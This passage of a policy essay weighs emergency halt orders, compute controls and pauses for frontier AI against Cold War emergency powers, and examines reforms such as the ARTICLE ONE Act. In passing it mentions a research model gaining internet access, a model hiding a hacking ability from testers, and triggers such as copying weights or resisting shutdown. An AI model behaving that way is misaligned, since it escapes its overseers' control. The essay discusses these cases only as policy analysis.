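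On September 12, Amodei published a more specific plan in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Perez, it proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies and coordinating "capability checkpoints", where developers would presumably assess their models before going further. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the plan the same day, and Altman committed OpenAI to accepting the evaluators.

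Embedded evaluators could ease the prisoner's dilemma, because a company is more likely to slow down if it can trust reports that its rivals have done so too. But a company could withdraw when its lead was at stake, which is when the arrangement would matter most, and none of the four companies is Chinese. Customers and smaller competitors might also worry about market leaders agreeing to limit how fast they improve their products, even for a good safety reason. The Defense Production Act is one way to protect such agreements from antitrust suits, as long as the Act remains in force and the president approves.

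Perez adds that pacing would not settle how to stop a system already running. A company that develops AI more slowly can still lose control of a model, although it would have more time to build controls first.

### OpenAI's eleven-day pause

A company can also choose to pause its own AI development. When Sanders and Casar announced their bill on September 3, they accused the leading AI companies of ignoring their past promises to halt development if their safeguards fell behind. This was somewhat unfair to OpenAI, which had already paused some training after the Hugging Face break-in. On September 20, OpenAI paused again, stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

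*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". During the pause, the company also postponed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent in completing its tasks but didn't meet the company's standard for avoiding unauthorized behavior.

The pause ended on October 1. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, reports that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of being instructed to. The company also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before release.

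OpenAI stopped its most important work, made identifiable changes and started again. This is evidence that frontier AI development can be paused in practice. A government could structure a pause the same way, stopping work because of a specific failure and allowing it to restart once that failure is repaired.

But OpenAI chose the condition, judged whether it was met and decided when to restart. Every idle day was expensive and gave competitors time to catch up, so the company had strong reasons to decide quickly that the condition was met. Eleven days may have been enough to cut off internet access, but that was too short a time to learn how to make advanced models reliably follow instructions. Company pauses are therefore likely to end too early, while the history of emergency powers suggests that government pauses could last too long.

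OpenAI seems to accept part of this criticism. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published during the pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The eventual aim is a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI acknowledges that AI is harder to assess than either, because new abilities appear at each level of capability. If regulators made safety cases compulsory, each training run would have its own test, and a company that failed would have to stop even if no one had declared an emergency. How well the system worked would then depend on who reviewed the documents and whether they could reject them.

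### Could governments lose the ability to pause AI?

All of these proposals assume that a government could still restrain AI when it decided to. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that governments could lose this ability. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to frontier AI development, but the paper also addresses governments that see no need for a halt today. It argues that if they might want to restrain AI later, they should avoid making that impossible now.

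Barnett starts from a plan for an effective pause, in which countries would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power and move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers. They would also track new chips from the factory, restrict research that made the limit easier to evade, and let other countries check their compliance. The plan depends on training a model requiring far more chips than running it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which are hard to hide, but the finished model can run on a few. Preventing the creation of a dangerous model is therefore much easier than controlling every copy afterward.

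That advantage shrinks as researchers find more efficient methods. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the low end, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 400 in five years. At the high end, it would take fewer than 30 in two years, and inspectors would have to find clusters small enough to fit in an office.

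Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the option to restrain AI and considers five of them almost impossible to reverse. The five include further progress in algorithms and the development or release of a catastrophically dangerous model. A country could not undo the latter by deleting the model, because it could not prove to its rivals that it had destroyed every copy. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Other changes, such as chips spreading to many small or secret sites, would be difficult but possible to undo.

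The argument about timing is persuasive. A government can wait until next year to pass a halt-order law, but it can't go back then and track the chips that companies sold this year. The argument also helps explain why someone who opposes a pause might support some preparations for one.

The strongest objection is that the preparations themselves give governments power. Barnett observes that largely the same infrastructure is needed to slow, steer or halt AI, and presents this as an advantage because governments could use the monitoring for milder policies. But it also means that a system built for a last resort would be available for ordinary political purposes from the start. Barnett discusses tracking AI researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work as one option for enforcing limits on research. The FBI's detention program also began by tracking people in case of an emergency,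 and the tracking became routine although the emergency never came.

Barnett also thinks that nobody may be able to tell when the point of no return is near, so recommends acting early. This is sensible if the early steps are cheap. The argument is less convincing for expensive steps, because the same uncertainty would justify acting at any time, and no evidence could show that a government had prepared enough.

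The measures vary widely in how much of a burden they would impose. A register of large chip clusters would impose a modest burden on a few companies and extend the kind of tracking that export controls already encourage. Restricting research would interfere with thousands of people's work and with what they could publish. Barnett expects that any pause lasting more than a few months would require some restrictions on research.

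## How far does the Cold War comparison hold?

Critics of halt orders and pauses can point to the Cold War and argue that the US government has already shown what it does with emergency powers. For that to count against new powers over AI, five premises have to be true:

1. In an AI emergency, officials would face the conditions that nuclear planners faced: a threat to the country's survival, evidence that few people could see, pressure to act fast, and wide discretion for the executive.
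2. Officials often abused the powers they prepared or used under those conditions, or kept them after the reason for them had gone.
3. The conditions were a main cause of this, so they would probably have the same effect again.
4. The differences between nuclear war and AI do not make the danger much smaller.
5. A government without special emergency powers over AI would do less harm than a government with them.

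If all five claims are true, Congress should refuse to create such powers. The first four alone support the weaker conclusion that the powers are dangerous and need strict limits.

### How similar are the conditions?

Nuclear planners knew that Soviet bombs existed and could calculate roughly what they would do. Nobody has that kind of knowledge about loss of control over AI, and people disagree widely about how likely it is. In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, Kornbluh (2026) writes that Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, thinks there is a meaningful chance that AI will take over within a year. But in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, Barrett (2026) advises readers to treat AI executives' apocalyptic talk as misdirection. Executives do have mixed motives, which is a reason to check their warnings against other sources, but it doesn't show that the risk is small.

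People accept extraordinary measures when they are afraid, so what officials and voters believe matters more for this comparison than who is right. Frazier and Klaassen cite a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity. In Plan D-Minus, by contrast, about 120 million Americans were expected to survive a nuclear attack uninjured.

The evidence about AI is slightly less concentrated than the evidence about Soviet plans was, but the companies that develop the models still have most of it. Kornbluh puts the budget of the government's AI testing center at about $10 million a year, while the Food and Drug Administration spends $2.1 billion overseeing drugs. Officials therefore depend heavily on what companies tell them, and they learned of the jailbreak behind the June 2026 order from Amazon. But an outside expert could then review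 that finding, which nobody could do with an FBI informant's report. This openness may not last. Rozenshtein borrows the phrase "double black box" from the law professor Ashley Deeks to describe AI in national security, where nobody fully understands how the system reaches its decisions and secrecy hides what the government does with it.

A missile attack would have left a president minutes to decide. Some AI emergencies could move that fast, but others would not. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face took nearly two weeks to discover, according to the news site Forkast, and officials could not have ordered a halt before then. Officials may also hurry when they don't need to. CEPA points out that Fable went offline within 24 hours of a corporate complaint, although the American and British governments had reviewed it before release. On the public evidence, officials could have spent a few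 days testing the complaint first at little risk.

The two cases are most alike in how much discretion the executive has. Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026) presents a forthcoming chapter by two law professors, who argue that many emergency powers have become "near-blank checks". Healy, of the libertarian Cato Institute, told Congress that the president can unlock most of the standby powers available in a national emergency with little more than a signature on the declaration. Export controls don't need a declaration, and Krikorian called them the administration's "fastest and least answerable instrument".

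Such discretion makes it hard to rule out bad motives. The R Street Institute notes that when the June order arrived, Anthropic was already in court with the administration over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk, a label no American company had received before. Nobody has shown that the order was retaliation, but the law didn't require officials to disprove it.

### Did those conditions cause the abuses?

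The FBI's detention list and Harry Truman's 1950 emergency are good evidence that officials abused some Cold War powers and kept others too long. It is less clear that fear, secrecy, haste and discretion were the main causes.

The presidential emergency action documents (PEADs) are a difficult case for that theory. All four conditions applied to them more strongly than to anything else in the period, yet no president is known to have used one, though this is weak evidence of restraint because the nuclear attack they were written for never came. The declared emergencies are difficult for the opposite reason. They were public, and there was usually time to reconsider them, but they lasted anyway. Richard Nixon's emergency over a postal strike was still in effect three years later, although the strike had never threatened the country's survival.

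Those emergencies lasted because they continued unless someone ended them, and the detention list survived because nobody outside the executive branch could check it. J. Edgar Hoover's long career at the FBI also helped keep the list in place, but he can't be the whole explanation, because several attorneys general went along with it.

Fear and haste probably made the powers easier to obtain, but the lack of end dates and outside review better explains what happened to them afterwards. This should encourage anyone who wants a well-designed AI law, because Congress can write an end date into a statute even though it can't make an AI emergency less frightening.

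### What the records leave out

Most evidence of Cold War abuses comes from investigators who were looking for abuses. The Church Committee had no reason to report at length on an official who considered using a power and decided against it, and such a decision may leave no document. An essay in the Yale Journal on Regulation credits much of the past restraint to informal norms, which depend on leaders who respect unwritten limits, and historians will have trouble finding evidence of such norms in an archive.

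Presidents never used most of the 470 emergency provisions that the Senate counted in 1973, and *In Event of an (AI) Emergency* finds that state legislatures have rarely invoked their continuity clauses. A history based only on scandals would therefore make emergency powers look worse than they were.

Secrecy biases the evidence the other way. The public learned details of the Security Index only because Congress obtained the FBI's papers, and the PEADs are still secret, so there may be abuses that nobody has found.

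The evidence on entrenchment is much better, because the Brennan Center's list includes emergencies that ended as well as those that continued. About half of the declarations since 1979 are still in force. Nobody appears to have published a similar count of abuses, so the share of emergency powers that officials misused is unknown.

### Where an AI emergency would differ

Doubt about whether an emergency has begun can last much longer with AI than with a nuclear attack. A nuclear explosion leaves no doubt. Warnings of an attack were less reliable, and in 1965 the head of Mount Weather thought a blackout might have been a Soviet strike, but that kind of doubt is over within hours. A runaway AI system might at first look like an ordinary failure, such as the faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike that grounded flights and disrupted hospitals in July 2024. Outsiders still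 can't settle how dangerous Fable's jailbreak was, months after Anthropic blocked it.

During the Cold War, a president had no reason to sign the presidential emergency action documents (PEADs) unless something looked like a nuclear attack. People may find it harder to agree on whether an AI emergency has started. If so, officials will probably use their powers more often, and more often by mistake, which makes emergency powers over AI riskier than the Cold War plans were.

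Continuity plans and pauses also have different aims. Continuity planners wanted to preserve the government after a disaster, while a halt or a pause is supposed to prevent one. Successful prevention is far more valuable, since no shelter or draft order would have saved most of the 48 million people projected to die in Plan D-Minus. Some Cold War planners hoped that preparation would also deter an attack. *In Event of an (AI) Emergency* quotes Edward Teller, known as the father of the hydrogen bomb, who said in 1957 that if the country prepared well enough to survive an attack, "then such an attack will never come". But deterrence depends on an enemy weighing the consequences of attacking, so it would not prevent an accident in an AI company's data center.

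If officials pause AI and no catastrophe follows, it will be hard to tell whether the pause prevented one or was unnecessary. The FBI's list of people to detain in a war had the same problem, because nobody could show that they would have stayed loyal. In this respect, the detention program is a closer precedent for a pause than the bunkers are.

Governments can do some preventive work without declaring an emergency or using extraordinary powers. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes how China is extending its four-phase emergency system (prevent, warn, respond and recover) to advanced AI. For the first two phases, the paper suggests that companies routinely test models for dangerous capabilities before deployment and decide in advance which safety measures each level of danger requires.

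Detention would have taken away people's freedom, whereas a halt order takes away a product. Anthropic published its objections the day it received the order and could afford good lawyers. Its users had fewer options. Kohli (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable*, describes businesses around the world losing a model overnight after building their work around it. That harm is real, but much smaller than imprisonment. Lyndon Johnson's limits on foreign investment are a fairer comparison for a halt order than the detention list, mainly as a warning that governments can put old emergencies to new uses.

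A pause could affect people more directly. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill includes long prison terms, and Barnett discusses tracking AI researchers. A government register of people who know how to build dangerous AI would be uncomfortably similar to the FBI's list.

Calling a pause temporary may also be misleading. A halt order can end when a company fixes the fault, but nobody knows how long a pause would last if it must continue until researchers can control more capable systems. If training efficiency improves as much as Barnett expects, the restrictions might even have to tighten over time. Legislators who expect lasting restrictions should say so and debate the pause as long-term regulation.

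The last difference is that controlling AI could make a government more powerful. Dwight Eisenhower had little use for a bunker in peacetime, but a president could use advanced AI every day. The cost of human labor used to limit surveillance, and the FBI cut down its last detention index partly because the paperwork had become a burden. Rozenshtein cites Project Maven, a Pentagon video-analysis program in which 20 people using AI can do work that once took 2,000. Rozenshtein also warns that the president's own AI systems might soon assess threats and determine what counts as an emergency.

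The government already has its own reasons to limit other people's access to AI models. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the White House asked Anthropic not to expand access to Mythos. Officials seem to have worried about hackers, but also that Anthropic didn't have enough computing power to serve more customers while supplying the government. An official deciding whether to restrict a model may therefore work for one of the customers competing to use it. Concentrated power would still be a danger if the government left AI alone, because a few companies would still control the best models.

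### Would it be safer to have no new powers?

Frazier (2026), in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, warns that fear of catastrophic AI risk threatens to "normalize the invocation of emergency powers" before any emergency occurs. In about 2023, The New Republic's *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution* had already called it "reasonable to declare a national emergency now" and defended using the president's war powers to take some control of companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind. Sanders's speech on the Senate floor in December 2026 also treated AI as an emergency that had already begun. Neither the article nor the speech had any legal effect, but each such argument from a respected source would make it easier for a president to justify declaring an emergency.

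But frequent use doesn't always make emergency powers normal. Frazier's own earlier article, *In Event of an (AI) Emergency*, observes that legal and social support for sweeping action by governors eroded in many states during COVID-19, and that many legislatures gained authority as a result. There is less sign of such pushback at the federal level, where Donald Trump began his second term by declaring emergencies much faster than earlier presidents had.

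The main reply to Frazier is that a government without suitable powers will improvise with unsuitable ones. The June order is the obvious example. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States has no trusted process for evaluating the security risks of frontier models, so officials use "blunt tools" such as export controls and closed-door pressure. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) likewise expects "ad hoc legal contortions" until Congress passes a proper framework. Transformer notes that the White House had no specific authority to block a model's deployment when it asked Anthropic to limit Mythos.

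Presidents improvised before the Cold War too, as Franklin Roosevelt did when he closed the banks. A president who believed an AI system was about to cause a catastrophe would probably act even if no statute fit.

A better law would help only if officials used it. The Justice Department ignored the detention law of 1950, and officials could likewise ignore a new law on halting AI if export controls remained available and were easier to use.

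Frazier is less opposed to preparation than the warning might suggest. The 2024 article recommends using the present "relative tranquility" to work out what the old state continuity clauses mean and to amend any that are unclear. This is consistent with the later warning, because a legislature can define a power early without anyone using it early. The remaining disagreement is over whether a power's existence tempts officials to use it. The many unused provisions of 1973 suggest that it often doesn't, but Johnson's investment limits show that an old power can be very tempting when a president has no other quick way to solve a problem.

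### Can emergency powers work well outside national security?

In *Emergency Powers for Good*, the law professors Chachko and Linos (2024) worry that scholars focus so much on abuses that they overlook emergencies that led to necessary reform. Chachko and Linos distinguish measures that restore society to its earlier state, such as lockdowns, from measures that transform it. They think courts should keep asking whether a restorative measure is necessary and proportionate. A transformative measure can't pass that test because it deliberately goes beyond the emergency, so they propose four other conditions. The measure must follow a severe crisis, be transparent and limited in time, have broad political consensus, and not discriminate against vulnerable groups, even indirectly.

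Donald Trump's border wall and Joe Biden's student debt plan fail this test because they lacked consensus. George W. Bush's 2008 rescue of the car industry passes because the leading Democrats also supported it. The European Union's pandemic recovery program, which nearly doubled the EU's budget, passes too.

In *Unlawful Actions for Good*, Schmidt and Kimbrell of the Americans for Prosperity Foundation reply that crises can create a "mirage of consensus", in which frightened people support measures they would normally question and opponents keep quiet to avoid looking disloyal. Schmidt and Kimbrell note that the Senate had already voted down a rescue for the carmakers, and that Bush paid for one with money meant for financial institutions. They also argue that transformative measures are not really temporary, and that the Constitution already has a way to establish consensus, which is to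 pass a law.

Chachko and Linos respond in *Emergency Powers Beyond National Security* that a measure must meet every condition, including non-discrimination, which they see as the check on consensus driven by fear. They keep the sunset clause requirement and intend the test for courts in stable democracies.

The rule against discrimination is valuable because it would have prohibited the internment of Japanese Americans in 1942, however many people supported it. But it only partly answers the point about fear, since a frightened majority can also agree on a bad policy that burdens everyone equally. The critics also have the stronger argument about the carmakers, because the measure failed when Congress voted on it, and support from party leaders is a poor substitute for winning that vote.

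Evidence from Europe supports both sides. Chachko and Linos examine more than a dozen uses between 2021 and 2024 of an EU treaty's emergency article, which an EU lawyer had called a "sleeping beauty". The article bypasses the European Parliament, but the measures had overwhelming or unanimous support from 27 governments of very different politics, which is much stronger evidence of consensus than there was for the car rescue. But the dormant article had become a regular tool within three years, and in September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, proposed making key parts of the recovery program permanent.

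Under this test, courts would normally treat a halt order as restorative and ask whether it was necessary and proportionate. A general pause would be transformative and would probably fail the first condition, because it is meant to take effect before the severe crisis happens. So even scholars who defend emergency powers offer little support for a pause by presidential order, and their critics would want Congress to decide anyway. Kornbluh's alternative to emergency rule is also ordinary legislation, with permanent duties for AI companies and independent tests of their models.

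### Which premises survive?

The claim that Cold War powers outlasted their purpose has the strongest support, because the evidence includes the emergencies that ended. Officials also abused these powers, but nobody knows how often.

Conditions in the Cold War and those surrounding AI are similar in executive discretion and public fear, but only partly similar in secret evidence and the need for speed. The claim that these conditions caused the damage in the Cold War is much weaker, because the lack of end dates and outside review explains more of it.

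Emergency powers over AI would be risky despite the differences from the Cold War. A halt order would hurt people far less than detention, and preventing a catastrophe could justify considerable disruption. But the unclear trigger, the uncertain length of a pause and the government's own interest in using AI add risks that the nuclear planners didn't have to consider.

The premise that governments would do less harm without special powers mostly fails, at least for halt orders, because the government has already halted two models without a law written for the purpose. The premise is stronger for a pause by presidential order, which few people on either side of the legal debate would defend. The argument from precedent therefore supports strict limits on a power to halt AI and leaving any pause to Congress, but it doesn't show that Congress should refuse to act.

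## What limits would keep a crisis power over AI temporary?

A power to halt AI systems needs limits that still work when officials are frightened or have come to like the power. Reformers have proposed many such limits for emergency powers, mostly without AI in mind. Each is meant to prevent something that has gone wrong before, but each also reduces the speed or flexibility that the government might need in a real emergency.

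### What officials would have to show

The National Emergencies Act doesn't define an emergency. In *The Constitution and Emergencies*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Canaparo and Larkin (2023) argue that adding a definition would be worse than leaving the term undefined, because judges would hesitate to tell a president that a crisis wasn't real, and a definition broad enough to cover unforeseen crises, such as the Soviet missiles in Cuba, would restrain very little.

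They are probably right about emergencies in general, but a halt order can have a much narrower trigger. Congress could list events that investigators can check, such as a model copying its weights to a computer outside its developer's control or resisting shutdown in a test. The AI Kill Switch Act has a list too, but parts of it are broad enough to cover minor misbehavior.

Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, argues in Literary Hub's *The President Has Too Much Power to Make War* that only an actual attack on the scale of September 11, never a threat alone, should trigger a terrorism emergency. The main reason to have an emergency power over AI is to halt a system before it hurts many people, and a trigger this strict would rule that out. Requiring an observed event or a failed test seems a fair compromise, though the list of triggers will miss some dangers. Officials who see one of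 those coming would have to persuade the company to act or ask Congress to change the law.

Someone other than the official who wants the order should also confirm the evidence. A 1792 law let George Washington call out the militia against an insurrection only after a Supreme Court justice or district judge certified that local law enforcement could not cope. Canaparo and Larkin note that Washington complied in 1794, during the Whiskey Rebellion.

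For AI, technical experts would have to do the certifying. Chatham House suggests giving government AI safety institutes a formal role in crises because they already have testing agreements with leading companies, but says the institutes would need political legitimacy and stable funding. An institute inside the department that issued an order might also find it hard to contradict its own secretary. In June 2026, an independent test could have shown within days whether Anthropic was right that weaker models matched Fable's results.

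Testing takes time, and a model that hides its abilities might pass. Congress could let an order take effect immediately but have it lapse after three days unless the evaluators confirm that the triggering event happened.

### Letting Congress read the draft orders

In the 1950s the Justice Department could disregard Congress's detention law because its own detention plan was secret. The REIGN Act would have given Congress access to presidential emergency action documents (PEADs), and a similar rule could give it access to draft orders for halting AI.

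The usual objection to disclosure is that it helps adversaries. Ackerman (2004) has a good answer, which is to control who reads the documents. The executive would have to give complete and immediate access to special oversight committees, in which the party that doesn't hold the presidency would have a majority. That party's members would have no reason to hide something merely because it embarrassed the president. They would probably still keep real secrets, because they wouldn't want voters to blame them for helping an enemy.

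Ackerman adds that much secret information soon loses its value. News of where the police are searching for terrorists may be useless to them a week later. Many software flaws are likewise dangerous to reveal only until someone fixes them. Disclosure is still risky, because committees leak, but a draft halt order doesn't have to include technical details that would help an attacker.

### Making an order easy to challenge

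Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers* (2026) points out that presidents lose little by trying a doubtful emergency policy, because it takes effect immediately and the courts move slowly. The delay can badly hurt the people affected. The Cato Institute describes the case of Garad Jama, an American citizen who ran a money-transfer business in Minneapolis. In November 2001 the government used IEEPA to freeze his business and personal accounts over suspected links to terrorism, leaving his family without money for rent or groceries. The government removed him from its sanctions list for lack of evidence only after nine months and a lawsuit.

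A court can review a halt order that is already in force without delaying it. Officials may object that review is too slow for an AI emergency, but that would be a serious problem only if a judge had to approve the order in advance. Slow review mostly harms the company and its customers. Ackerman thinks a challenge to mass detentions after an attack would take about a year to reach the Supreme Court, so a halt-order law should set deadlines, perhaps a hearing within a week and a ruling within two weeks.

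A judge working that fast could wrongly release a dangerous system, but is more likely to approve a bad order, given how often courts have deferred to presidents. A narrow trigger helps because a court can more easily decide whether a model copied its weights than whether there is an emergency.

Each order should also specify what the company must do to restart the system. Legal scholars sometimes call the lack of such terms an "exit problem". An essay from Temple University uses the phrase for laws that explain carefully how an emergency begins but not how it ends. The June order to Anthropic had this problem. Investigators may later learn that they chose the wrong test for restarting the system, or the company may train its model to pass the test without making the model safer. Officials should therefore be able to change the conditions, but only if they publish reasons that a court can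 check.

A ban on unrelated uses would address what Lyndon Johnson did with the Korean War emergency. Canaparo and Larkin write that Barack Obama later used the emergency declared after September 11 to get around spending limits at a naval base in Bahrain. For AI, such a ban should stop officials from using a halt order to win a contract dispute like the Pentagon's with Anthropic. Officials who found a second, unrelated danger would need a second order, which is a small burden.

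Ackerman would also make the government pay $3,000 a week to innocent people detained after a terrorist attack. Similarly, compensating a company for a mistaken halt order would make officials more careful. But a leading model can earn so much that the possible bill might also deter them from issuing a necessary order.

### Who has to win the vote?

Automatic expiry and congressional approval are the safeguards with the most support, and they work best together. Aftergood (2019) explains in *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of "National Emergencies"* that an emergency now continues unless Congress can override a veto, while reformers want it to end unless Congress votes to continue it.

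Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, so 34 senators or 146 representatives can keep an emergency in force. If Congress had to approve the continuation, as reformers propose, 51 senators or 218 representatives could end it. In 2019, according to the Cato Institute, the House voted 248 to 181 and the Senate 53 to 36 against Donald Trump's border emergency. Those majorities were 38 and 7 votes short of two-thirds, but under the reformers' rule either vote would have ended the emergency.

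The main bill is the *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), which Chip Roy, a Republican, and Steve Cohen, a Democrat, introduced in the House of Representatives on August 20. It would change the National Emergencies Act in several ways:

- A declared national emergency ends after 30 days unless Congress passes a joint resolution approving it.
- Congress approves the president's chosen powers from a list and can strike out any of them.
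- Congress has to approve the emergency again every year.
- If Congress refuses, the same president can't declare another emergency over the same circumstances.
- The president has to report to Congress on the reasons for the emergency, its likely length and its cost.

The bill also limits Senate debate on the resolution to 10 hours, after up to four hours on whether to take it up. Without a time limit, 41 senators could end an emergency by refusing to let the debate finish, even if most of Congress wanted the emergency to continue.

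One exception comes from continuity-of-government planning. If an attack or another emergency physically prevents Congress from meeting, the 30 days start only when it reconvenes. Some exception is necessary, but this one would leave a president unchecked for as long as Congress could not meet. Ackerman notes that Germany's constitution provides for a small joint committee to stand in for both chambers.

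Similar bills have come close to becoming law. A Senate committee approved an earlier version by 12 votes to 2, according to POGO's *Bipartisan Coalition Urges Senate Leadership to Allow a Vote*, and in December 2021 the House passed a package that included a 20-day limit. *Congressmen Cohen and Roy Reintroduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act Requiring Congressional Approval* (2026), from Congressman Steve Cohen's office, reports that a House committee approved the bill in September 2024. The new version is before three House committees, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10132 (119th)* (2026).

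### One halt order under two rules

Suppose a new law lets the commerce secretary halt an AI model and gives independent evaluators three days to confirm the reason. The secretary halts a model that seems to have hidden a hacking ability from its testers. The company later says it has fixed the fault, but the secretary disagrees. Every member of Congress votes, and 55 senators and 240 representatives side with the company. The president supports the secretary.

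| | Congress must override a veto to end the order | Congress must approve the order's continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | The company takes the model offline. | The company takes the model offline. |
| Day 3 | The evaluators confirm that the model hid the ability. The order continues. | The evaluators confirm that the model hid the ability. The order continues. |
| Day 30 | Both chambers vote to end the order and the president vetoes the resolution. Opponents are 12 senators and 50 representatives short of an override. | Only 45 senators and 195 representatives vote to continue the order, so it lapses. |
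| Day 180 | The order is still in force, and the company has probably lost most of its customers to rivals. | The model has been back online for five months. |

The two rules have the same effect until day 30. The June order lasted only 19 days, so neither would have required Congress to vote on it. In the first month, the limits on a halt order come mainly from the evaluators, the courts and the restart conditions.

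The right-hand column also shows the main risk of requiring approval. If the secretary was right and the fault is still there, Congress has put a dangerous model back online. A majority of one chamber could do this for partisan reasons or because the company lobbied it. Congress could reduce the risk by letting a court extend an order for another month if the evaluators still find the fault. But an order that Congress has refused to approve should not last much longer than that.

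### What the reform bills would miss

The ARTICLE ONE Act exempts an emergency as long as the president uses only IEEPA. A president could therefore use IEEPA to stop a company from serving foreign customers without ever needing Congress's approval. The Cato Institute calculates that presidents have relied on IEEPA for more than 90 percent of modern declarations, so most emergencies would stay under the old rule.

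Without the exemption, Congress would have to hold dozens of votes on sanctions that hardly anyone opposes. Cato endorses a solution from Andrew Boyle of the Brennan Center. New uses of IEEPA would expire after 90 days unless Congress approved them, and Congress would then vote once a year on whether to renew all the sanctions programs together. Members could propose amendments only to remove a program. The government would also need a warrant to freeze an American's assets, and the target would get notice and a hearing.

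Even this would not have affected the June order, which relied on export controls. To keep officials from getting around a new halt-order law in the same way, Congress should make it the only statute they can use to shut down a model within the United States. The drawback is that if the new law had a gap, no other statute could fill it.

The *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), introduced in the House in February, would allow some uses of the Defense Production Act only to address a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. Controls on civilian supplies could last a year, plus an extension of up to 180 days. In June the bill's sponsor, Warren Davidson, proposed the same limits in an *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which would have attached them to the annual defense bill. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, from the Congressional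 Research Service, describes the new conditions as "potentially limiting when Title I may be invoked".

As written, the emergency condition probably would not have stopped the Pentagon from demanding Claude on its own terms, because both texts put the condition in the subsection on controlling the general distribution of materials in the civilian market. The power to compel contracts is in the subsection before it, where the main change is to delete the words "or appropriate", so that the president would have to consider an order necessary. If Congress wants to tie compelled contracts to a declared emergency, it should put the condition in both subsections. The protection would still be weak, because a president can declare an emergency with a signature.

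### Would renewals become routine?

Critics of expiry dates can point to the National Emergencies Act, under which the president's yearly renewals became a formality. Requiring Congress to vote on each renewal is better, because members have to take a public position and the president can't decide alone. But legislatures can also renew emergency powers out of habit, as Congress has with the Defense Production Act. When Ackerman was writing in 2004, Israel had been under a state of emergency since its creation, although its law limited each declaration to a year and required a vote of parliament to renew it.

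Ackerman would make emergency powers harder to renew over time. The president could act alone for one week if the legislature was in session, or two if it wasn't. A simple majority could then continue the emergency for about two months. Extending it another two months would require 60 percent of the vote, the two months after that 70 percent, and every later renewal 80 percent.

Under this schedule, the halt order in the example would by day 180 be near the end of the period that requires 70 percent. To continue it, the secretary would soon need the votes of 80 senators and 348 representatives, so 21 senators or 88 representatives could end it. Ackerman thinks presidents who expected such votes would use their powers more gently from the start. Legislators who had supported the emergency early could also turn against it later without looking weak.

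Ackerman designed this schedule for mass detention, where each extra month does more harm to people who are probably innocent. It fits AI less well because a model that was dangerous in January may be just as dangerous in July, when a fifth of the Senate could release it. But by then Congress would have had six months to pass an ordinary law about the model, which would need no supermajority. If the schedule were only a statute, Congress could also repeal it by simple majority.

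A fixed time limit is simpler. Canaparo and Larkin would end every declared emergency after two years at most, even if Congress wanted to extend it. They take the number from the Constitution, which forbids funding the army for more than two years at a time, even during an invasion. They also want Congress to repeal emergency powers for any situation in which it could act fast enough itself, noting that Congress declared war on Japan the day after Pearl Harbor. The Roman Republic had a stricter limit. Ackerman reports that it appointed about 90 dictators over 300 years, each for no more than six months, and that none exceeded that limit.

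### Halt orders, compute controls and pauses

The same safeguards would look quite different for each kind of power. The table shows one way to apply them.

| Safeguard | Halt order | Compute controls | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A listed incident or failed test | Evidence that chips are reaching a banned user | An act of Congress |
| Expiry | 30 days | One or two years | A date in the law, at least a year away |
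| Approval by Congress | To go past 30 days | To renew the controls | Before the pause starts |
| Disclosure | Draft orders | Draft rules and enforcement records | The whole plan, in public |
| Court review | Within days | Within days for an order to one company, otherwise at normal speed | An early ruling on whether the law is constitutional |
| Technical evidence | A test of the halted model | Studies of what the restricted chips can do | Regular reports on whether the risk has changed |
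| Banned uses | Winning contract or political disputes | Monitoring lawful customers' work | Using records on researchers for other investigations |
| Restart | The company passes a stated test | The buyer shows that the chips are secure | Developers meet a published safety standard |

A 30-day expiry suits halt orders because companies can often fix a specific fault within weeks. Anthropic blocked the Fable jailbreak in less than three weeks, and OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days.

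For compute controls, a short expiry would do more damage. Officials can't recall chips that a company exported while the controls had lapsed, and buyers who expected a lapse would wait for it. Data centers also take years to plan, so companies need to know what the rules will be. But the export rule of November 2026 has no expiry date. A reasonable middle course would let officials impose urgent controls immediately and give them a year to replace those controls with an ordinary rule, after public comment. A vote every two years could then decide whether to keep the rule.

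A short expiry could defeat a pause. If a pause had to be renewed every 30 days, developers would keep their staff and chips ready and start training as soon as either chamber failed to renew it. Other countries would have little reason to join an American pause that might end next month. Ackerman's rising majorities would be even worse, because a pause would need 80 percent support after about half a year.

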